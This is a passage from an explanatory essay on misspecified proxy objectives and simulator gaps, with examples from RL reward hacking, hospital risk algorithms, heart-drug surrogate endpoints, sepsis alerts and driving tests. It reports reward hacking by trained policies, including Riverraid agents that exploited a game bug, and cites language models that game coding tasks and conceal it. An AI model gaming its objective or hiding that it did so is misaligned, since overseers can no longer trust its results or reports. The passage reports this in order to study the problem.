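Three of the five tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of how reward hacking depends on the learner. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

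They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, for example by counting hard acceleration too little relative to commuting time. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commuting time. One US health-care algorithm similarly used the cost of treating patients to measure how ill they were. A proxy with a *scope* error measures too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

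True reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies: three of the four with ontological errors, one of the four misweighted ones, and the only one with a scope error. In four of the five cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the motorway task, small networks trained on average speed let the controlled car merge, slightly slowing the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, since the cars already on the motorway far outnumbered those waiting to join. A developer who had tested only the smallest networks would have had little warning of this. One of the researchers reviewed policies of different sizes trained on this proxy and, leaving out unclear cases, judged 16 acceptable and 7 problematic.

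Size was not the only factor. Letting the traffic controller choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, both rewards rose early in training, but the true reward later declined. This resembles the rise and fall in the two-feature example, although the cause may be different.

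The count of five depends on which objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used a measure of health risk as the proxy and total cost as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. So one of the five failures is a policy that kept a simulated patient safer at a higher price. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but made health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin.

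Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply bad ones. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs of each of two policies, one from the first 1% of training and the one that reached the highest proxy score. The correlation was lower in the trained policy but usually still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. This can happen because some runs of a single policy do well on both measures when traffic happens to be light, so the correlation doesn't show whether changing the policy would improve both.

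Very high correlation did go with an absence of reward hacking, so the strength of a correlation is somewhat informative. The only negative correlation was for average speed in the motorway task, which also had the worst reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed when the cars drove like people. They compared individual moments, while Pan and colleagues compared whole runs, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a change of sign between driving policies is what one would expect if the correlation depends on the policy as much as on the proxy.

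These networks were small by later standards and acted only in simulations. But Neth cites more recent work in which language models game coding tasks and conceal it, so the problem has persisted in better models.

Some of the misbehaviour came from a bug rather than from the proxies. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible. Larger networks mostly learned to fly better and raised the true score too. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the beginning of a level while the game ran on, so they survived without flying.

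### Picking a winner in the simulator

Optimisation makes simulators less reliable even without such a blatant bug. Suppose a team has 100 braking policies that would each score 87 out of 100 on real roads. The simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, so every policy's simulated score is right on average. The team picks the policy with the highest simulated score.

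The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring policy therefore scores about 92, which overstates its true performance by 5 points. If the team requires a score of 90 for release, a policy chosen at random has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, while the top scorer of the 100 has a 99.9% chance.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions. A manager who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

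$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $i'$ is truly at least as good as $i^*$, and the right-hand one holds because the estimate for $i^*$ is at least as high as the estimate for $i'$. The last expression is the error for one fixed option, and that error averages zero. The overestimate for the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

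When the options are equally good, the overestimate grows with their number, but more and more slowly. It is 0.85 standard deviations for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and about 3.9 for 10,000. In the braking example, going from 100 policies to 10,000 would raise the overestimate from 5 points to nearly 8.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. It shrinks when one is clearly better than the rest, because that option is then usually chosen on merit. An error in Smith and Winkler's original simulation made the overestimate appear to shrink faster than it does. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05. The old figures still circulate,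 for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

Errors that all the options share also weaken the curse. If the simulated tyres grip too well and this adds 3 points to every policy's score, the ranking doesn't change and choosing the winner adds no further error. In practice, only some of a simulator's errors will be shared, and the rest are unlikely to be the same size for every policy. A simulator may model gentle braking well but be much less accurate at the limit of tyre grip. The scores of policies that brake at the limit will then scatter more widely, so these policies will get more of the very high scores, and selection will favour the policies that the simulator scores least reliably.

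In the example with 100 equal policies, choosing the top-scoring one does no harm because the others are just as good, so the harm comes only from believing its score. In the two-feature example, by contrast, optimisation makes the real outcome worse.

Retesting the top-scoring policy on new simulated scenarios removes any part of its score that came from a lucky draw of scenarios, but errors built into the simulator will favour the same policy again. Testing in a different simulator is a better check. The driving models tested on road turns did much worse in other simulators than in their own, though differences between the simulators may explain some of the drop.

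Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates sceptically, by combining each one with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose a team's policies have averaged 80, and their true quality and the simulator's errors each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The team should then treat a policy that scores 88 as an 84, halfway between its score and the average. Ben-Haim asks where such prior figures would come from. A team that has built several similar systems may have them, but a team working on its first probably won't.

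### Training against the simulator's errors

Training searches far more thoroughly than a team comparing finished policies, and it can shape a policy to fit the simulator's particular mistakes. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate *simulation optimisation bias*. They consider a robot whose physical properties $\xi$, such as masses and friction, are uncertain. The developers draw $n$ sets of properties, build a simulator for each, and look for the policy settings $\theta$ with the highest average score $\hat J_n(\theta)$ across the $n$ simulators. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the score with properties $\xi$, the bias is

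$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The term to the left of the minus sign is the best policy's average score in the $n$ simulators used to train it. The term to the right is the highest average score any policy could achieve over the whole range of properties. The difference is never negative, even if the draws are fair, because the policy is chosen partly for how well it fits the peculiarities of those $n$ simulators. The difference shrinks as $n$ grows.

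In their example, a catapult stands on either Mars or Venus. The passenger doesn't know which, and has to set the spring so that the shot goes as low as possible on average. When settings are compared on 30 sampled worlds, the best one appears to average about 0.9 metres lower than any setting really could.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. On the ball machine, the policy trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values failed 38 of its 40 trials. Policies trained across many varied simulators mostly worked. These results don't show how much of the single-simulator policy's failure came from optimisation bias, since a policy can also fail because the simulator was wrong about the motor or the friction.

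The inequality also assumes that the real machine's properties come from the range the developers sampled. If the real motor responds more slowly than any of the simulated ones, adding more simulators from the same range will reduce the calculated bias to almost zero, but the policy may still drop the ball.

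## What do proxy objectives leave out?

A proxy objective can mislead even when no policy exploits a loophole or a bug. One of the best-documented examples is a hospital algorithm that predicted its proxy accurately but passed over many of the patients who most needed help.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access that outsiders rarely get to its inputs, its predictions, the objective it was trained on and the patients' later health records. Their main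 sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether they would benefit from it.

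Cost was a reasonable label because sicker people generally cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

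Measured by cost, the algorithm treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

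Unequal access to care explains how both results can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest difficulties with transport, work and childcare, along with discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients also had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted cost more accurately would have reproduced the gap in spending more closely.

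A simulation swapped healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, so an algorithm using the previous year's records could not be expected to match this result.

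They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
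| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On the first two measures, the labels differ by a few percentage points and each looks defensible, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one label to another. A team that compared the algorithms only on overall accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered.

Doctors' reviews barely corrected the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest in each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

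The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues were then working with the company, unpaid, to put better labels into a future version. The reduction shows that the change worked on the company's data, but it isn't evidence that hospitals received the new version or that other manufacturers changed their labels.

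The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count probably understates need in the group with worse access to care, and the true bias may be larger than the measured one. The programme was meant to help people, and the hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, but none of the three labels measures whether they do.

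### Drugs that calmed the heart and raised deaths

The health-cost algorithm only predicted its proxy, but doctors treating a patient try to change a proxy, which is riskier than predicting it. Clinical researchers call this kind of proxy a *surrogate endpoint*, meaning something a trial measures in place of the outcome that matters to patients, usually because it appears sooner or more often.

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with more of these beats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats. According to Veeva's entry for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an earlier pilot study tested four drugs against placebo in 500 patients but was too small to show any effect on deaths.

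CAST tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so treatment had improved the surrogate in every participant. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on either of the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

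Some of the extra deaths were of a kind the surrogate was not supposed to predict. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for those would have had no warning either. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that patients with few or no symptoms should not take these drugs after a heart attack, even though the drugs may suppress abnormal beats.

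### The surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses arrhythmia suppression, the subject of CAST, as its example of the *surrogate paradox*. In this paradox, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 similar patients take a drug. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a 10% chance of dying within the year, and the others have a 2% chance. The drug cuts the number of patients with frequent extra heartbeats from 500 to 100.

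| Group | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500 patients, 10% die | 500 patients, 2% die | 60 |
| Drug, if only the beats matter | 100 patients, 10% die | 900 patients, 2% die | 28 |
| Drug, if it also adds 5 points to everyone's risk | 100 patients, 15% die | 900 patients, 7% die | 78 |

In the last line, the drug fully succeeds on the surrogate measure, and patients with fewer beats still do better than patients with more, but 18 more people die than on placebo. Suppressing the beats saves 32 lives, so the drug is harmful overall if its added risk exceeds 3.2 percentage points.

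In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As *Informed decision-making* explains, a valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether two treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists. The treatment must affect the true outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the two must be correlated. The fourth condition is the demanding one. Once the surrogate $S$ is known, knowing the treatment $Z$ must add nothing to the prediction of the true outcome $T$:

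$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

The drug on the last line fails this. Among patients with few extra beats, 7% die on the drug and 2% on placebo. Extra beats and deaths correlate in both groups, and that correlation would not have revealed the problem.

Checking the fourth condition requires data on deaths in both groups, and once researchers have those data, they no longer need the surrogate to judge that drug. They want to use it for the next drug, but that drug may have a different direct effect. Researchers also usually treat the condition as met when the remaining effect of treatment is not statistically significant, so a surrogate can pass simply because the trial was too small to detect the effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

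A surrogate can also be misleading when it shares a cause with the outcome. Suppose the extra beats in the example kill nobody and are only a sign of a damaged heart, which carries the 10% risk. The drug stops the beats in 400 of the 500 patients with damaged hearts but changes nobody's chance of dying, so 60 patients still die, not 28. The group with few extra beats now includes those 400, so 5.6% of it dies, compared with 2% on placebo. The drug appears to harm people directly, although it harms nobody. With other numbers, the same confusion can hide a real effect. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns for this reason that meeting Prentice's criteria does not establish a causal link between the effects on the surrogate and the outcome.

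Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a third way the paradox can arise, in which the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the true outcome in others. They favour using many past randomised trials to estimate the effects on the surrogate and the outcome in each trial, then calculating how likely a new trial is to show a gain on the surrogate and harm on the outcome. Even if the two effects are strongly correlated, some risk remains when treatments tend to have small effects, because a small benefit can easily turn out to be a small harm.

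A driving company could do something similar with its software releases by recording how much each one changed both the proxy and the crash rate. This would be much better evidence than a correlation across ordinary trips, the kind of evidence that failed in the motorway task. But few releases stay on the road long enough for their crash rates to be measured.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had measured how well it worked.

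Such studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects the doctor's judgement and comes too late to be much help.

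Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally, with Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition, as its label. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems while the first version ran silently in the background. The second version did better in all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

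Each system's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The lead time in the last column runs from a correct alert to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 7.1 hours |
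| Oregon | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

AUC is a poor guide to how much lead time the alerts gave clinicians. Michigan had the lowest AUC and the longest lead time, while Emory had one of the highest AUCs and the shortest lead time. In Oregon, about a quarter of the correct alerts gave clinicians no lead time.

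Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. The analysis therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. The number of patients excluded this way depends on how fast a hospital's staff can draw and process blood, not on the quality of the model.

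The label also misses sepsis that nobody recognises or treats. Sepsis-3, as applied here, counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. Without both, a patient with sepsis is recorded as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, though it could have been especially valuable.

Alerts can also change the labels. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient comes closer to meeting the definition of sepsis, and the alert is more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this problem and give two reasons to think it was small. Recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This is good evidence that the switch didn't distort the labels, but weaker evidence about alerts in general, since the old ones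 may already have been distorting them.

The model's alerts take up much of the staff's limited attention. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for 8 hours cuts the number, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. The hospitals bought the model to save lives, but the study did not measure whether it did. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

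### Rewards for driving

A reward function for a car has to account for many things. Knox and colleagues name eight attributes of a good drive: progress, time taken, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Miles per collision, a common measure, covers two of them. The right weights for these attributes also vary with the place and the people affected. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers paid too little attention to reward design, and added that good driving depends on the weather and the type of road.

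Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward function. The first looks for rewards for driving habits, such as staying in lane, which they object to. The second tests whether the function ranks two journeys the way people would. One car stays parked, and the other drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Everyone agrees that staying parked is better, but seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could estimate both scores gave the crash a higher score.

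It is easy to accidentally write a reward function that scores a crash higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 40 for a collision. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it finishes with 10 points, while a parked car has none. Raising the penalty to 150 fixes the ordering because the trip with the crash then scores −100.

The third check asks how much risk the function tolerates. A completed trip in the example earns 100 points, so if $p$ is the chance of completing it, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

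$$100p - 100(1-p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.5.$$

A car could crash on every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres, and still score as well under the function as a parked car. The crash penalty would have to be 5 million points for a parked car to outscore one that crashes more than once in 500,000 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine published functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as estimated for a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked one. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where tolerating crashes is reasonable.

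Small crash penalties can be defended because a learner that crashes constantly at first and loses millions of points each time may end up never moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which would at least require the developers to write down that value.

Their fourth check examines the behavior of trained policies for signs that they exploit a loophole in the reward, such as circling forever to collect points for progress. The other four are warning signs and don't prove that a reward function is wrong. One is a missing attribute, since a reward that leaves out comfort doesn't penalize violent acceleration. Another is double counting, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover the same dent. The last two are an incomplete description of the task and tuning by trial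 and error. All eight research teams that explained their process had adjusted the reward until the learned driving looked satisfactory. This removes faults that show up in the setting where the team tests the driving, but may leave others that show up elsewhere.

Comparing the scores a proxy objective gives to imagined journeys can show what it leaves out, without any training runs or crashes. But someone has to think of the right pair of journeys to compare. If nobody thinks of the car behind, a score based on the distance to the car ahead will pass every comparison.

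### Questions that expose an omission

Developers can't list everything that a proxy ignores, but the same few contextual factors recur often enough to be worth checking each time.

| Contextual factor | Where it mattered | A question that would expose its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Black patients cost less than White patients who were equally ill | If two people have the same need but one finds it harder to get care, do they get the same score? |
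| Workflow | Staff faced 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each case within 12 hours | Who has to act on each output, and how many can they handle in a shift? |
| Timing | At Emory, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians acted | Does the output arrive while it can still change what somebody does? |
| People's reactions | A sepsis alert can prompt the tests and drugs that define a case | Could people's response to the system change the records used to judge it? |
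| Who bears the harm | Hard braking protected the gap in front and worsened the collision behind | Who could be hurt without the score getting any worse? |
| Long-run effects | Heart drugs suppressed extra beats, and the excess deaths emerged over the following months | What harm could appear after the measurement ends, and who would still be counting? |

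## What do simulators and synthetic data leave out?

A braking system can score well on a sensible proxy in simulation and still fail on the road because the simulator modeled the road inaccurately. Only some of a simulator's errors matter for any given question, and it is hard to find out which.

### Six parts of a simulated drive

Each of the six parts into which Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test tends to go wrong in its own way.

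The *scenario* is the road and the weather. Simulated roads usually come from a map or a designer's template, so they tend to have fresh lane markings, no gravel and no roadworks newer than the map. A designer also chooses which scenarios to include, and a set chosen to provoke failures can't show how often those failures would happen in ordinary driving.

*Other road users* in a simulator often follow a script or a simple rule. A scripted pedestrian crosses at a steady pace whatever the car does, while a real one may freeze, run or step back. Some researchers train simulated drivers on recordings of real ones so that they react more naturally, but the recordings contain few near-collisions, where reactions matter most.

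*Perception* covers the sensors and what the driving software receives from them. Some simulators skip this part and give the software a perfect list of nearby objects, so the test can't show what happens when the camera misses one. Others draw the scene, and the image may differ from a real one in colours, lane markings or the shapes of people and cars. For lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, simulators have to reproduce how rain weakens the pulses and how much light each surface reflects. A neural network can respond differently to two images that look alike to us, so it is not enough for a simulated image to look realistic to a person.

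*Localisation* is the car's estimate of its own position. A simulator has the car's exact position, and it is easiest to give that directly to the driving software. A real car has to estimate its position from satellite signals, its sensors and a map, and an error of a metre or two can put it in the wrong lane.

*Actuation* is the physical response of the steering, brakes and tyres. A car's braking distance from speed $v$ is roughly

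$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 12.3 metres if $\mu$ is 0.8 and in about 14 metres if it is 0.7. A simulator that assumed 0.8 on a road where the true value was 0.7 would stop the car nearly 2 metres too early.

*Control hardware* is the computer that runs the driving software, and the usual error in simulating it is in timing. Suppose a simulated car braking from 50 km/h stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian. If the computer in the real car takes a tenth of a second longer to react, the car travels another 1.4 metres before it begins to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. A simulator that pauses the simulated world while the software computes will never show this collision.

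### What 235 studies measured

Researchers have worked on some of these parts much more than others. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the Scopus publication database in May 2026 and found 4,195 papers from 2018 onwards that matched their terms. They removed papers from venues whose peer review they could not verify and divided the remaining 3,186 among three reviewers, who kept 235 studies that measured the reality gap in driving tests or tried to reduce it. For each study, they recorded which parts were real and which were simulated, both in the test and in whatever it was compared with.

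| Part of the test | Studies that left it out of their setup | Studies that compared against real content for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 11 | 141 |
| Other road users | 40 | 112 |
| Perception | 51 | 112 |
| Localisation | 105 | 67 |
| Actuation | 99 | 64 |
| Control hardware | 92 | 54 |

"Real content" includes recordings, so these are not counts of live road tests. A study of camera images also has good reason to leave out the brakes. Still, localisation stands out because seven studies had it among their research targets, but none treated it as the main aspect of the gap or as one of several equal aspects.

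Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and 103 of those did not also set out to measure it. The most common approach was to put real equipment into the test, for example by surrounding a real car with virtual traffic. The next most common was to generate more realistic images or scenes. Fifteen of the studies that only tried to reduce the gap did not substantively evaluate whether they had succeeded.

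The researchers mainly took four kinds of measurement: sensor data and perception (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), the physical motion of the vehicle (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies used more than one kind, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Using several kinds matters because a difference in one may have no effect on the next, or a large one. For example, a more realistic picture of a pedestrian may not change the braking, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a collision.

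Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore argue that closing a visible gap does not show that simulated and real tests would produce the same verdict. They did not measure how often the verdicts differed. Even the 61 studies may have reported two kinds of measurement without checking whether one affected the other.

Reducing one error in a simulator can even make its test results less accurate. For example, a simulator might draw pedestrians so badly that the software notices them 2 metres too late, but also give the tyres so much grip that braking takes 2 metres less than it would on the road. The two errors cancel, and the simulated car stops where the real one would. If the team then improves the images but not the tyres, the simulated car stops 2 metres too early, although image comparisons would show an improvement.

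The mapping is a limited picture of the field. It excludes industrial reports, where much of the testing by driving companies would appear, and usually only one reviewer decided whether to include a paper. It also doesn't grade the papers, so a careful test with a real car counts the same as a weak comparison of images.

### Artificial rain

Even a test with a real sensor and real water can have a reality gap. Developers can't schedule natural rain, so they test lidar by driving through a lane fitted with overhead sprinklers. They usually describe the artificial rain by its nominal intensity, the number of millimetres an hour that the equipment is set to produce.

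The rainfall a test facility produces can differ considerably from its nominal setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at a German facility where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. They also cite a lidar experiment in which the number of points returned from a target fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this apparent improvement to the nozzles, which they had changed between settings, altering the size and spread of the drops.

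Xia and colleagues examined one facility in detail, at its "drizzle" setting. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres under three nozzles. At each point, an instrument sorted the drops into a grid of 32 sizes and 32 speeds. They compared each grid with grids from real rain of similar intensity, drawn from more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. This gave each point a realism score, on which 1 would be a perfect match.

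In real rain, larger drops fall faster. The drops followed this pattern at some points under the sprinklers, but at others far too many were small and slow, possibly because the nozzles had broken the water into mist. The rain was not most realistic where it was heaviest.

A car drives along a line, so the team combined the points on each of several parallel paths into one equivalent intensity:

$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

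Here $R_i$ is the intensity at point $i$ and the weight $w_i$ is that point's realism score, so unrealistic points count for less. They then gave the result an uncertainty band, which starts from how much the rain varies along the path and widens if the drops are unrealistic or the lidar's readings fall outside the range seen in real rain. To check the lidar readings, they placed a dummy 20 metres away and used the same model of lidar as in an earlier set of recordings made in real rain.

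| Path, from one side of the lane to the other | Average intensity (mm/h) | Equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |

At a single setting, the equivalent rainfall on one path was 2.4 times that on another less than 2.4 metres away. Two laboratories could therefore both report a test in "drizzle" even though their test conditions were quite different.

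Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received more points from the dummy there than it would in real rain, so a test on that path could create false confidence. The readings on paths II and III were at or below the bottom of the real range, which could create false alarms. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which had steady rain and lidar readings closer to those in real rain.

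The recommendation is only relative, because realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46 are far from 1 and nobody has established what score a lidar test needs. The lidar readings also helped set the uncertainty bands, so their agreement with real rain is not an independent check on the choice of paths. But the basic finding, that one setting produced very different rain across the width of a lane, comes directly from the measurements and doesn't depend on the scoring.

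### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Sprinklers can't produce a tornado, and someone has to build each object in a conventional simulator by hand. A *world model* avoids this by learning from recordings how scenes change. In its classical form, it predicts the next state of the world from the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \mathcal{WM}(s_t, a_t).$$

For driving, the state can be the latest camera images and the action can be a turn of the steering wheel. Running the model in closed loop with the driving software generates a synthetic drive.

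In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced such a simulator in *The Waymo World Model*. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene by specifying the car's actions, rearranging the road and traffic, or describing what they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

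According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, so they struggle with situations its cars have not encountered. Waymo's model draws on knowledge from general video, which is meant to fill that gap. It can also change the car's route through a recorded scene. Simulators that reconstruct scenes from recordings break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because the recordings lack the necessary views. A generative model fills in those views with invented images. Waymo can use these altered routes to examine whether its car could safely have kept going when it gave way.

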